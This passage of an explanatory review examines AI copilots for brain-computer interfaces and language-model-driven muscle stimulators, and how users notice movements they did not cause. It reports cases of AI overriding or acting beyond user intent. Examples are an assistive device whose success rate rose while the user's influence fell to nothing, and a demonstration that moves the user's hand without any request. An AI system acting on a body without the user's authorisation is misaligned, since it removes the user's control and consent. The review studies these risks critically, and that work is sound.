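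EEG also picks up eye movements, so a decoder can learn where a person is looking and appear to read attempted movement. The researchers designed a training task to rule this out. A prompt such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, and the cursor moved towards it only when the decoder detected the named action, so looking at the prompt did not help. The team also tried to recover the prompt's position from the network's internal activity and did no better than chance. This gives some assurance that the "user" part of the mixture came from what the person was attempting to do.

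In the main cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets around a circle and stay on it for half a second. The cursor copilot was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The paralysed man reached targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast on average.

The arm copilot used an overhead camera and vision software to locate four blocks and four crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm over the table. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of an available block or cross, the copilot took over and picked up or put down a block. In the blending formula, a jumped to 1 at that distance.

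In the simpler arm task, participants had to move one block to one cross. A trial ended when they put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of moving time. The table shows how many trials each participant completed successfully.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
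| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man could do this task only with the copilot, and even then he failed two times out of three. He did much better at a longer task, in which he had to move all four blocks to four crosses in a prompted order. According to the review, his success rate was 93 per cent with the copilot, and he could not complete the task without it. He did seven of these sequences. Placing 26 of the 28 blocks on the right cross would give 93 per cent, but no number of whole sequences out of seven would. The longer task let him correct mistakes, for instance by picking a block up again from the wrong cross. That probably explains much of the difference between the two scores.

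These results come from people whose signals suited the system. Two other people with paraplegia did not show clear enough EEG changes when they attempted leg movements, and the team did not continue with them. Lee and colleagues say that other actions might have worked for them. The 3.9-fold gain was measured in one man, so it is little evidence of how many paralysed people would benefit.

### Could the scores tell help from an override?

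Nagarajan cites the UCLA study for the benefits of shared control, but warns that better performance can hide a loss of user control. The task score rises when the arm reaches its target, even if the AI dominates the movement. For example, the device used by the woman who can no longer reach her phone had a rising success rate as her influence fell to nothing.

The UCLA arm tasks guard against this better than that example might suggest. The experimenters told participants which blocks to move and where, so an arm that went to the wrong block lost points. The team also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a participant's actions into the prompted sequence. The copilot's rule for picking up and putting down blocks did not depend on the prompted order. An arm that set blocks down on crosses at random would get about a quarter of them right. The paralysed man got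 93 per cent right, so his signals must have chosen most of the destinations. The copilot supplied the accuracy he lacked at the end of each reach.

The copilot's choice of target did prevail in one episode. For the man's first four sequences, the arm acted only on the block or cross that ranked highest on a formula combining its distance with the direction of his decoded movement. Twice the arm reached a cross and failed to put the block down. Once it failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one instead. Lee and colleagues kept these errors in their results, although the errors lowered the man's scores. The scores don't identify the source of an error, because a wrong block counts the same whether the decoder misread him, the copilot chose badly or he made a mistake himself.

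The scores also don't measure how well the system serves a user who changes her mind, because the experimenters fixed the goal before each trial and nobody had a reason to turn back halfway. At home, a person may steer her arm over a glass on the way to something else, and under the one-inch rule the arm would pick it up. It would be useful to record, as Nagarajan suggests, how much help the system gives, how often users override it and how much control they feel they have. She also proposes running the same decoded signals through different levels of help, so that any difference in the outcome must come from the help. This is harder for continuous movement because people react to what they see the arm doing, so a recording made with one level of help would not match what the same person would have done with another.

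### Three levels of autonomy in a simulated kitchen

The Araya study compared three levels of help, and participants reported how each one felt. Thirty healthy adults worked in 15 pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each person controlled one robot through an eye tracker, EEG and a muscle sensor on the jaw. Each pair had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both people, and tried all three levels in random order.

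With assisted teleoperation, participants steered the robot with their eyes, selected objects by looking at them and chose an action such as "pick" or "place" by imagining a movement. With shared autonomy, they only had to look at a destination, and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink through EEG, and the robot did the rest.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
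|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Mean completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Mean time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Both higher levels clearly beat assisted teleoperation. The gap between 80 and 66.7 per cent is two trials and is not statistically significant. It also has an obvious explanation that has little to do with autonomy, since full automation relied entirely on the weak EEG signal, while shared autonomy used the much more dependable eye tracker to select objects. The researchers say a fully automatic mode with eye tracking might have done better.

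The evidence on felt control is equally weak. Participants tended to report more control under shared autonomy than under full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The paper's introduction also says that assisted teleoperation scored significantly worse for sense of agency, but its results don't support this. Participants generally preferred full automation because it was faster and easier, though they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. Healthy volunteers in a simulation give up little by letting a robot choose how to reach the food. Someone who depends on the robot every day might value that choice more, or might prefer not to have to make it.

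In the study, after the EEG software selected one of two actions, the participant could veto it by clenching her jaw, and the robot then carried out the other action. Software recognised the clench correctly 96 per cent of the time, so participants could rely on it to correct a mistake. But if a participant wanted neither action, clenching her jaw would only start the other one.

### Copilots for implants

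People with implants have also used computer assistance, mostly as a training aid. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), two people who had lost control of their hands after neck injuries moved a cursor using electrodes implanted in their brains. They first watched the computer move the cursor while they attempted the matching thumb or finger movement. They then took over, and the researchers reduced the computer's help after each block of trials as the decoder improved.

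In a newer approach, the user chooses the goal and the machine does nearly everything else. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used existing recordings from monkeys' brains to direct a simulated robotic arm, so no animal or person controlled the arm live. One program reads a brief stretch of brain activity once, at the start of the task, and turns it into a goal. A second program then uses cameras to guide the arm through the whole grasp.

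The team built a test that separates the user's influence from the machine's. Each scene contained three coloured cubes, and in training the arm had picked up each cube equally often in every layout, so the scene gave no hint of the target. This amounts to removing the prior from Bayes' rule. The researchers then swapped the brain recording for one made with a different goal and left everything else unchanged. The arm's behaviour changed to match the new goal, which shows that the brain signal determined which cube it grasped. In the best version, the arm completed the right grasp in 81 per cent of 132 new scenes. A similar swap in a copilot for patients would show how far the person's signal still determined the goal.

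The signal also worked when the researchers read it before the monkey moved. They took it from the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, and in one recording it produced more completed grasps than a signal read after the cue to move. Reading the signal early could make the device feel faster to a patient. But Li and colleagues cite evidence that the premotor cortex represents several possible reaches before the animal selects one. A device that acted on this early activity might carry out a reach that its user was only considering.

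Reading the goal only once keeps moment-to-moment noise out of the movement, but if the software misreads the goal, the error lasts for the whole task. Each attempt could run for up to 1,400 control steps, or about 23 seconds at the speed the team reports. The software does not read the brain signal again during that time, so a patient who changed her mind after two seconds would need some other way to stop the arm.

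## Language models that move muscles

The UCLA copilot chose among eight blocks and crosses that its designers had told it to look for. A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text, can respond to requests nobody planned for. Three teams have connected one to electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), so that the model decides how the user's body should move. All three devices are wearable prototypes with electrodes on the skin, and their designers intended them for people who can already move.

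### From a spoken request to a muscle contraction

Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026) built the most developed of the three at the University of Chicago and describe it in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*. Earlier EMS devices of this kind replay movements that a programmer wrote in advance. One could make its user shake a can of spray paint, but it would also make her shake a can of cooking oil, which doesn't need shaking. The team wanted a device that could work out a movement for an unfamiliar object.

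Their main example is a traveller in Germany who cannot open a window that tilts inwards from the top. She wears glasses with a camera and microphone, and a suit that tracks her posture and can stimulate her muscles through 80 channels. She asks, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation?"

The software sends her request, a picture from the glasses and her location to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that handles images as well as text. The model first writes a short tutorial on opening this kind of window. It then turns the tutorial into a list of movements that suit her current posture. Finally, it matches each movement to an entry in a knowledge base of movements the electrodes can produce.

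Fixed rules, with no language model involved, then compare the plan with a table of joint limits. The rules block impossible movements, such as turning the neck 180 degrees. They can also spread a movement over several joints. If the plan turns the wrist 45 degrees and the wrist can turn only 14, the elbow turns the other 31. The rules allow any movement that is anatomically possible, even if it is the wrong one.

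### Confirming and stopping

Before it stimulates any muscles, the system reads out a summary such as "I will move fingers and arm" and waits for the user to say "EMS, continue".

The summary names the body parts but may leave out what they are about to do. In one of the team's examples, the camera showed a bicycle's handlebars, the request was "EMS help me", and the system produced instructions to brake. When the request mentioned the clip that locks a cycling shoe to its pedal, the system produced instructions to free the shoe. If the summary mentioned only her fingers, the cyclist would not know that they were about to squeeze a brake.

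One confirmation also covers a whole sequence of movements. After each movement, the system takes a photograph, which GPT-4.1 uses to choose the next movement from the planned list. The model can skip a step or repeat one up to five times. The user has therefore authorised movements that she knows only in outline, which makes the test of scope hard to apply if one of them surprises her.

The wearer can stop the stimulation by saying "EMS stop". A separate program handles this command, so it still works when the rest of the system is busy. She can also move against the stimulation, and everything stops if the suit detects a joint moving in the opposite direction to the plan. Hitting an obstacle can also stop the system, because the software doesn't distinguish a collision from a refusal, and stopping is sensible in both cases.

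Holding still is a weaker veto. The system stops stimulating only after three seconds without movement. It then either ends the interaction or skips to the next movement, depending on a setting the user has chosen.

### How good the plans were

The team measured the value of each part of the system with an ablation study, which removes one part at a time and compares the results. Three of the researchers, with 23 years of EMS experience between them, wrote reference plans for 12 tasks, including opening the window, cutting vegetables and taking the stone out of an avocado. The team calculated how many changes would turn each generated plan into the reference plan, and weighted the changes by seriousness. An extra movement counted for 1 point, a movement on the wrong side of the body for 2 and a missing movement for 6.

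| Version | Weighted score (lower is better) | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without body posture | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without context (image, location, specific request) | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without joint limits and user preferences | 30.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with a list of valid movements | 45.6 | 19 |

The team's claim of about three times fewer errors compares the weighted scores in the first and last rows. Without the weights, the full system made about half as many errors. A missing step can ruin the task, so a heavy penalty is reasonable, but the result depends a good deal on a scale the team chose. On the four tasks meant to show the value of knowing the user's posture, the full system needed more changes than the version without posture, 11 against 9. It did better only after weighting, with a weighted error score of 19.3 against 35.0.

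The full system never matched the experts' plans exactly. Those plans averaged fewer than eight movements, so ten changes is a lot. But the penalty was only about 1.5 points per change, so few of them can have been missing movements. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that there is more than one way to open a window, so a plan that differs from the experts' may still work.

Producing a plan took 23.6 seconds on average. That is tolerable for a stuck window, but the user's hand or the object may have moved by the time stimulation starts. The team expects newer models to be faster and make fewer mistakes.

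### What people did with wrong instructions

Because no such system will always be right, the user study concentrated on what happens when it is wrong. Twelve people with an average age of 25 each attempted six tasks, which made 72 trials. For the window, the stimulation was correct from the start. For the other five tasks, the researchers deliberately began with a faulty plan:

- The plan for a child-proof pill bottle left out the push that releases the cap.
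- The plan for a magnetic sweeper pulled the release lever before the sweeper had picked up any nails.
- The plan for a disposable camera included pointless elbow movements.
- The plan for an avocado tool turned the neck instead of the hand.
- The plan for a spray can shook the left hand while the participant held the can in the right.

Participants thought aloud as they worked. They received a correct plan only if they asked the system to think again.

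Participants completed the task in 92 per cent of all trials and in 90 per cent of those that began with a faulty plan. In five of the six failures, the participant painted with the spray can but did not report understanding that it needed shaking. In the sixth, the participant could not open the pill bottle.

Participants recovered from the errors by asking for a new plan in 65 per cent of trials, which is the closest figure Ho and colleagues give for how often people noticed them. Some asked as soon as a movement seemed illogical, while others let the stimulation run and saw that it had not worked. One participant, whose left hand was only pushing the paper around, said, "I am pretty sure this isn't right."

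In another 28 per cent, participants succeeded without asking for a new plan. Some had clearly noticed the error. One realised that the shaking was in the wrong hand and did it with the other. Others found a purpose in movements that the researchers had designed to have none. When the stimulation moved one man's elbow during the camera task, he concluded that "it's trying to let me look through this window", meaning the viewfinder. He completed the task, but this does not show that he could tell a mistaken movement from an intended one. People may come up with a reason for a movement because they expect the device to have one.

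The participants treated the stimulation as a hint. All 12 understood that it could not aim for them and adjusted their own aim, and some added force when the stimulated movement was too weak. They made an average of about 15 requests each to repeat the whole sequence, and rated their understanding at 5.8 out of 7. One said that the "body's intuitions help notice errors right away", whereas written instructions have to be read and sometimes checked. These remarks concern what the movements meant, and the study did not measure how much control people felt they had.

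The study also did not test the confirmation step. The researchers silenced the announcements to see how people reacted to the stimulation alone, and they generated the plans in advance to avoid the wait. An experimenter listened for spoken commands and pressed the keys. The study shows that healthy adults can often work around bad instructions from a device they can ignore. It is unknown whether users would listen to the announcement or just say "continue" out of habit.

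### FlightAxis

FlightAxis, a system from Zhejiang University in China, goes further in letting software start the movement. It stimulates a learner's forearm while she practises in a flight simulator (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, *Hand by Hand*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o receives data on the aircraft's position, angle, speed and acceleration, and relevant passages from flight manuals. It determines what the learner should do with the control stick, and the software converts this into stimulation.

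When the next stage of the flight approaches, a pulse of muscle stimulation that rises and then fades prompts the learner to begin it. If the aircraft drifts off course, a pulse that grows stronger pushes her arm in the correcting direction, and a voice names the instrument she should look at. The paper does not describe any request or confirmation for each movement. The designers intended the stimulation as a suggestion, so that a learner who disagreed could still move the stick the other way.

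The researchers checked 6,747 of the model's outputs, one for each second of simulated flight, and reported 93.2 per cent accuracy. At that rate, the model would produce a wrong output about every 15 seconds, although many outputs presumably call for no stimulation. The researchers then recruited 36 students who had never flown, even in a game. One group practised steep turns with FlightAxis and the other practised alone. Both groups took the final test without stimulation.

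The results give little support for the paper's claims. The abstract reports significantly shorter completion times, but the results section reports no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.220). The groups also did not differ significantly in speed control, bank angle or heading. They did differ in how much of the time they kept to the right altitude, which the paper presents as an improvement from FlightAxis. The direction of the change is unclear, but the assisted group's average changed by only two percentage points between the tests before and after training, compared with 21 for the group that practised alone.

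The learners were positive about the device that moved them, even though it had not measurably improved their flying. They said it alerted them to problems they had missed, but that it sometimes overcorrected and might restrict experienced pilots too much.

### Human Operator

Human Operator is a demonstration that six people built in 48 hours at *HARD MODE*, an MIT Media Lab hackathon for hardware that uses AI, in March 2026. It won a prize there. The user says "Hey Operator" and makes a request. The software sends the words and the view from a head-mounted camera to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which plans a movement. A small circuit board then switches on the current to electrodes that move the user's wrist or fingers.

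Min (2026) reports in *What if AI could move your hand?* that the team's demonstrations show the device making a user wave, play notes on a piano and form an "OK" sign. The team has published no trial, success rate or count of errors. One member's account, *Human Operator*, also mentions sign language and "fine motor tasks", but gives no measurements. It calls the project "a provocation" meant to start a discussion about agency and control, and a weekend's work may be enough for that purpose.

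The team's instructions for running the Human Operator software don't describe a confirmation step before a movement or a spoken command to stop one. They include a second demonstration in which the software detects a ball in the camera's view and triggers a movement to avoid it, without a request from the user. A confirmation step wouldn't work here because the ball would arrive before the user answered. The designers leave much of the responsibility for safety to whoever uses the device. *Human Operator*, by He, Danry and colleagues, warns that EMS can be dangerous and "requires calibration, caution, and informed consent".

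### Who starts, checks and ends the movement

| | Chicago system | FlightAxis | Human Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user asks and then confirms | The software, from flight data | The user asks; in the ball demonstration, the software starts it |
| Who checks it | Joint-limit rules, then the user | The learner, once she feels it | The instructions describe no check |
| How it ends | The plan finishes, the user says "stop" or moves the other way, or three seconds pass without movement | The pulse finishes; the learner can oppose it with the stick | The planned movement finishes |
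| Evidence | 12 tasks compared with experts' plans; 12 users, without the confirmation step | Checks of the model's output; 36 novices in a simulator | Demonstrations only |

The Chicago system has the strongest protections on paper, and they suit its purpose because someone trying to figure out how a window works has time to ask, wait and confirm. FlightAxis and the ball demonstration respond to events, and faster events leave less time for these steps.

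A Japanese announcement from AIST in November 2026, *体の動き出しは機械が、動く方向は人が決めるインターフェースを開発*, describes an EMS interface in which the machine starts the arm moving and the person chooses the direction. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a signal, and stimulation can get them moving sooner. But according to the announcement, if the start is left entirely to the machine, the arm may make a movement the person did not intend.

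### If the electrodes were implanted

No one has implanted a system like these, so what follows is hypothetical. Pedro Lopes, who supervised the Chicago work, told the University of Chicago that the suit is not something people can wear in everyday life. Someone has to place and calibrate the electrodes, and the current tingles. Implanted electrodes could remove much of that trouble. The woman with the phone and the glass could ask for help with a pill bottle at any hour, without waiting for a carer to fit a suit. She would gain far more than a traveller with an awkward window, because she cannot open the bottle at all.

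But the suit's software carries on as long as a joint moves as planned, so it could not distinguish her inability to resist from her agreement. She could refuse only by speaking, and someone with ALS who also could not speak would have no way to refuse.

She would also find it harder to recover from errors. The study's participants used their own muscles to move an action to the correct hand, improve the aim and add force. She could only ask for another plan and wait another 20 seconds or so, perhaps with her hand already around the wrong object. If her injury had also taken the feeling from her arm, she would have to notice the mistake by sight. Her stimulator would also have to do the whole task, including the aiming and gripping that the participants did for themselves. The 92 per cent success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the system would work for her.

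A user also takes off a wearable device at the end of each session and can refuse to put it back on. An implant that is always on has no such break. If it asked for consent before every movement, she might have to say "continue" hundreds of times a day, so she would have good reason to give standing consent for routine tasks. The device could then start movements in response to sensor data, as FlightAxis does, without waiting for a request.

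## Whether people notice that a movement was not theirs

If an implant can start a movement without a request, its user may be the only person able to notice that she had not authorised it. Whether she would notice depends largely on her sense of agency, the feeling of causing a movement. In experiments with muscle stimulators, people say they did not cause a movement if they were not trying to move. But when the stimulator produces a movement slightly before they would have made it themselves, they often say they caused it.

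### Prediction and inference

The most widely used explanation of this feeling is the comparator account. When a person closes her hand, her brain sends a command towards the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will look and feel. It then compares the prediction with the signals that come back from her eyes, skin and joints. If they match, the movement feels like hers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* describes an early version of this idea. Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its commands to the eye muscles to predict how the image on the retina will shift, and then cancels the shift, so that a room doesn't seem to swing round when someone looks across it.

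A muscle stimulator normally produces a movement without any command from the brain, so the brain has no prediction to compare with the feedback. The woman with the phone and the glass is an exception because her motor cortex still issues commands, although her injury stops them from reaching her arm. If the stimulator closes her hand as she attempts to close it, she should feel that she did it herself, which is a large part of what makes a restored movement worth having. If the advisor sends her hand to the glass instead of the phone, what she sees will not match what she predicted.

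She may have less to compare if her injury has also left her without feeling in her arm. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, note that people with sensory loss might have a weaker sense of agency. She could then be unsure about her own movements as well as the machine's.

Veillette, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Overlapping Cortical Substrate of Biomechanical Control and Subjective Agency*, object that the comparator account explains why people lose the feeling of agency but not why they have it. The account also doesn't predict which mismatches people will detect. Some go unnoticed, and in some cases what happened even replaces a person's memory of what she had intended.

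Another explanation is that people work out afterwards whether they caused a movement. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that they believe they caused an action when they thought of it just before it happened, the result matched the thought, and nothing else seemed to have caused it. All three conditions can be met even when the person did not cause the action. In *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling* (Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen, 2014), 12 adults moved a cursor with a hand they could not see. When the computer generated the cursor's movement, participants still said it was theirs about half the time.

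People also misjudge their control over brain-computer interfaces. *Mine Works Better* reviews experiments in which people tried to control a device by imagining movements while the researchers supplied fake successes. Some participants felt in control when they had no control. In Evans, Gale and colleagues' *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), a mismatch between the decoded brain activity and the feedback generally weakened the sense of agency, except when the mismatch corrected a poorly controlled action. An AI advisor is often meant to make such corrections, so they may not weaken the user's sense of agency.

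The two explanations are compatible. The brain may rely on prediction when it has good signals from the limb and on inference when it does not.

### Stimulating the brain of an awake patient

Some of the evidence comes from patients whose doctors stimulated their brains during surgery or while investigating an illness. None of these patients had an AI-controlled implant.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of awake patients, and the current sometimes moved a hand. He wrote in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) that when he asked patients about this, they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." When the current made a patient utter a sound, the patient said that Penfield had pulled it out of him. The comparator account fits these answers well, because the patients had planned nothing. But they also knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brain, so they had an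 obvious other explanation for what happened.

José Delgado reported a different case in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). He stimulated the front part of one patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that connects the cortex with deeper structures. The patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were searching for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient considered the movement spontaneous and always had a reason for it, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise."

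Delgado could not tell whether the patient had invented these reasons or whether the current had produced a hallucination, such as a noise, that gave the patient a real reason to look round. This is a single case, but it is a rare report of someone explaining a whole sequence of stimulated movement as their own.

Fried and colleagues (1991) studied 13 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes over the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the brain that helps prepare movements. At some sites, stimulation produced an urge to move a particular part of the body or a feeling that it was about to move. At some of these sites, a stronger current produced an actual movement. If a device could produce the urge first and then the movement, the user would have the prior thought that Wegner's account requires, and she might find nothing odd about the movement.

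Desmurget and colleagues (2009) separated intention from movement in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. One said, "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs and mouths moved, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

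A user probably has a good chance of recognising a movement as foreign if the current enters at the muscle or the motor cortex, but she may not recognise it if the current enters areas where the brain forms intentions. The implants that currently restore movement do not stimulate those intention-forming areas. The patients in these studies also had epilepsy, tumours or other illnesses that may have affected what they felt.

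### Moving a finger slightly early

Experiments that stimulate muscles through electrodes on the skin allow a more controlled test. Nearly all the participants have been healthy. In Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes's *Preemptive Action* (2019), 12 people tapped a target with their ring finger as soon as it appeared on a screen. A single pulse of current also made the finger tap, at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling of the current. After each of 50 taps, the participant rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

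When the pulse came at the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to the participants' normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but the stimulation no longer made them faster. Taps up to 80 milliseconds ahead of a person's normal reaction averaged 5.13, and taps 160 milliseconds ahead averaged 1.89.

The researchers fitted a curve to these results. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it can be written as:

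agency = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (g − t₀)))

Here g is the number of milliseconds gained over the normal reaction time, k (0.017) sets how sharply agency falls as g increases, and t₀ (77.6) is the gain at which agency is 0.5. The formula gives an agency of 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds, and 0.20 for 160.

An 80-millisecond gain is therefore a compromise that loses about half the feeling of agency. Ratings for gains of up to 80 milliseconds also varied widely, so the average of 5.13 includes both taps that people felt were fully their own and taps that they felt were not. One participant said of the taps he rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS."

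A second experiment, with 12 new people, tested why timing matters. The stimulator fired 160 milliseconds after the target in each of these conditions:

- Participants tried to tap, and the pulse moved the finger.
- Participants relaxed, and the pulse moved the finger.
- Participants tried to tap, and the pulse only made the skin tingle.

Relaxed participants gave an average rating of 1.1. Those who were trying to tap when the pulse moved their finger gave significantly higher ratings, though lower than the 6.4 for taps accompanied only by tingling. The pulse and its timing were the same whether participants relaxed or tried to tap, so their intention caused the difference in ratings.

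Kasahara and colleagues chose 160 milliseconds by assuming a normal reaction time of 280 milliseconds, then subtracting the desired gain of 80 and a 40-millisecond equipment delay. But the second group's average reaction time was 229 milliseconds, so by the same arithmetic the stimulation was only about 30 milliseconds ahead of a typical participant. The second experiment is good evidence that intention matters, but it provides little evidence about whether people accept a gain of 80 milliseconds.

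The strength of the current also matters. The preprint *Moderate Electrical Muscle Stimulation During Voluntary Movement* reports that people who were already moving their wrists felt about as much agency with weak to moderate stimulation as without any.

### Who gets the credit when there is a choice

Tapping a target involves no choice, but in *Whose touch is this?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues gave 15 people one that was easy to get wrong. The word "RED" appeared in blue on one side of the screen and "BLUE" appeared in red on the other, and participants were told which word or colour to touch. In earlier trials without stimulation, they took about 516 milliseconds and were right 77 per cent of the time. In the 1,680 trials of the main experiment, the stimulator made either the correct or the wrong hand press, at one of seven moments from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the words appeared.

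When the person and the machine pressed different sides, participants generally considered the answer their own if they had pressed first, but not if the machine had. They had plenty of evidence to judge by, since they could feel tingling and movement in a hand they had not meant to use.

If only one side registered a press, or both presses were on the same side, participants took more credit for correct answers than for wrong ones, even when the stimulation came at the same moment. People often take credit for successes and blame something else for failures, and participants seem to have done this with their own finger movements.

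Some of this difference may have another cause. The screen showed the result as soon as it detected a press, so a participant who was about to press the other side might have stopped. The researchers would then have counted the trial as agreement, although the machine had overruled the participant. Since people usually chose correctly, this would have happened mostly when the machine was wrong, lowering the ratings for wrong answers. The size of the effect is also unclear. Tajima and colleagues report that ratings reached the halfway point with stimulation at 327 milliseconds for wrong answers and 379 for right ones, but they state in the text that right answers reached it with earlier stimulation.

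The possible bias towards success is troubling when an AI advisor controls the movements. If the advisor usually got the right result, its user might take those movements for her own and notice its influence mainly when something went wrong.

### Brain activity and felt agency

Ratings could be guesses that people make when the question appears. Veillette and colleagues tested this in *Temporal Dynamics of Brain Activity Predicting Sense of Agency over Muscle Movements* (2023). They used software to keep adjusting the timing of electrical stimulation so that people reliably felt a sense of agency over the movements it produced. They could predict individual answers from two signals in EEG recordings, an early response to the stimulation and a later, longer-lasting pattern.

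The early signal appeared within 100 milliseconds of the start of stimulation, according to Veillette and colleagues' 2024 preprint. That is probably too early for guesswork, so the answers probably reflect, at least in part, how the movement felt at the time. There was also later activity, so inference may have contributed too.

In the 2024 study, the team adjusted the stimulation until participants claimed about half the button presses as their own. Four people took part in brain scans, and the team analysed the agency results of three. On the great majority of trials, the machine triggered the press before participants could press the button themselves. The presses they claimed and those they disowned came at largely the same delays, so a participant could claim one press and disown another that the machine had produced in the same way and with the same delay.

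EEG cannot yet reliably show whether someone felt in control of a movement. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* notes that the signals researchers have linked to agency differ substantially from study to study, as do the tasks. Even a perfect test would detect only whether the person felt in control, which may not match what caused the movement.

### Intentional binding

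Ratings can be biased, so researchers also look for measures that don't ask about control directly. The best known is intentional binding. When people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the two as closer together in time than they were. Early research found this effect after voluntary movements but not after involuntary ones, so many researchers have treated a stronger effect as a sign of greater agency.

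Researchers can measure binding by asking people to estimate the delay between the press and the tone. They can also have people watch a clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where the hand was when they pressed the button or heard the tone. The researchers then compare these reports with those from trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone. Suppose a person judges a press on its own to be 21 milliseconds earlier than it was, but when a tone follows, she judges the press to be 15 milliseconds later than it was. Her judgement has shifted 36 milliseconds towards the tone.

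Those are the average figures for voluntary presses in Nagai's *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (2024). Forty-eight people took part, and the tone came 250 milliseconds after the press or the tingle.

| What came before the tone | Shift of the first event towards the tone | Shift of the tone towards the first event |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary press | 36 ms | 86 ms |
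| A press made by the stimulator | 13 ms | 57 ms |
| A tingle that moved nothing | 15 ms | 72 ms |

The tone shifted in all three conditions, even when nobody had pressed anything, so the study relied on the shift of the press. That shift was statistically significant only for voluntary presses. This does not establish that the shift differed between conditions, because the study did not compare them directly.

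In a second experiment, 17 people released a switch and pressed it again, while the stimulator helped with the press after a delay of 0 to 100 milliseconds. Nagai concluded that only the 20-millisecond delay preserved agency, because the shift of the press was significant only at that delay. But the average shift there was 23 milliseconds, the same as when participants pressed without help, and the shift was larger at 60 milliseconds. The 20-millisecond result was significant because participants varied less. They also gave that condition a median rating of only 4 out of 7, which is hard to reconcile with preserved agency.

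A third experiment used the 20-millisecond delay in a reaction task with ten men. The stimulation made them faster, and their ratings of agency were not significantly lower than when they pressed unaided, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

A more basic objection to intentional binding is that it may arise because people believe one event caused the other, whether or not they intended either. People show a similar effect when a machine causes the event, or when they watch a replay of their own earlier actions in virtual reality. Binding is also a noisy measure. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* explains that researchers need many trials to compare averages, so they cannot use it to judge a single movement. Even if the measure were valid, it could not establish whether the woman felt in control of a particular reach for the glass.

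### Acting on a signal that comes before the movement

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants when to move, so they knew roughly when the movement would happen. A device for everyday use would have to detect the intention to move. *Sense of Agency in Closed-Loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype that tries to do this using the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that begins up to two seconds before a voluntary movement.

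Participants tapped a screen whenever they felt the urge. The software learned from these taps and then checked the EEG ten times a second. When it detected an approaching movement, it stimulated the muscle that bends the ring finger. In tests on recorded data, its average F1 score was about 0.7 out of 1. This score combines the share of real movements the software detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The team could not calculate it while the system was running live because they had no way to know what participants intended.

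In the study's 2024 manuscript, ten people each completed 75 trials in three conditions. They felt most in control when they tapped by themselves, less with the brain-triggered system, and least when the stimulator moved them at random. The order is clear, but the reported differences between the conditions are inconsistent with one another, so it is hard to say how much more control people felt with the brain-triggered system than with random stimulation. Intentional binding did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants underestimated the delay before the tone by 161 milliseconds after their own taps, 162 with the system and 135 when the stimulator moved them at random.

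Poor accuracy probably explains much of the lost control. The researchers set the software to allow false alarms in 15 per cent of idle one-second recordings. Participants waited two or three seconds before each tap. If each second were independent, a three-second wait would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Several participants thought the stimulation was random, and some recalled only three or four occasions when it coincided with their intention. When it did, one person called it "more of a collective movement", while another felt excluded from the decision to tap.

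A more accurate detector would remove many of these errors, but it could act too early. Gehrke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people had to cancel a movement they were about to make when a red dot appeared. They could do so only if the dot appeared at least 200 milliseconds before the movement began. The readiness potential starts well before that point, so a device that acted on its early stage, or on early activity in the premotor cortex, could produce a movement the user had not settled on but might still feel she had made.

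### A man whose hand did the opposite

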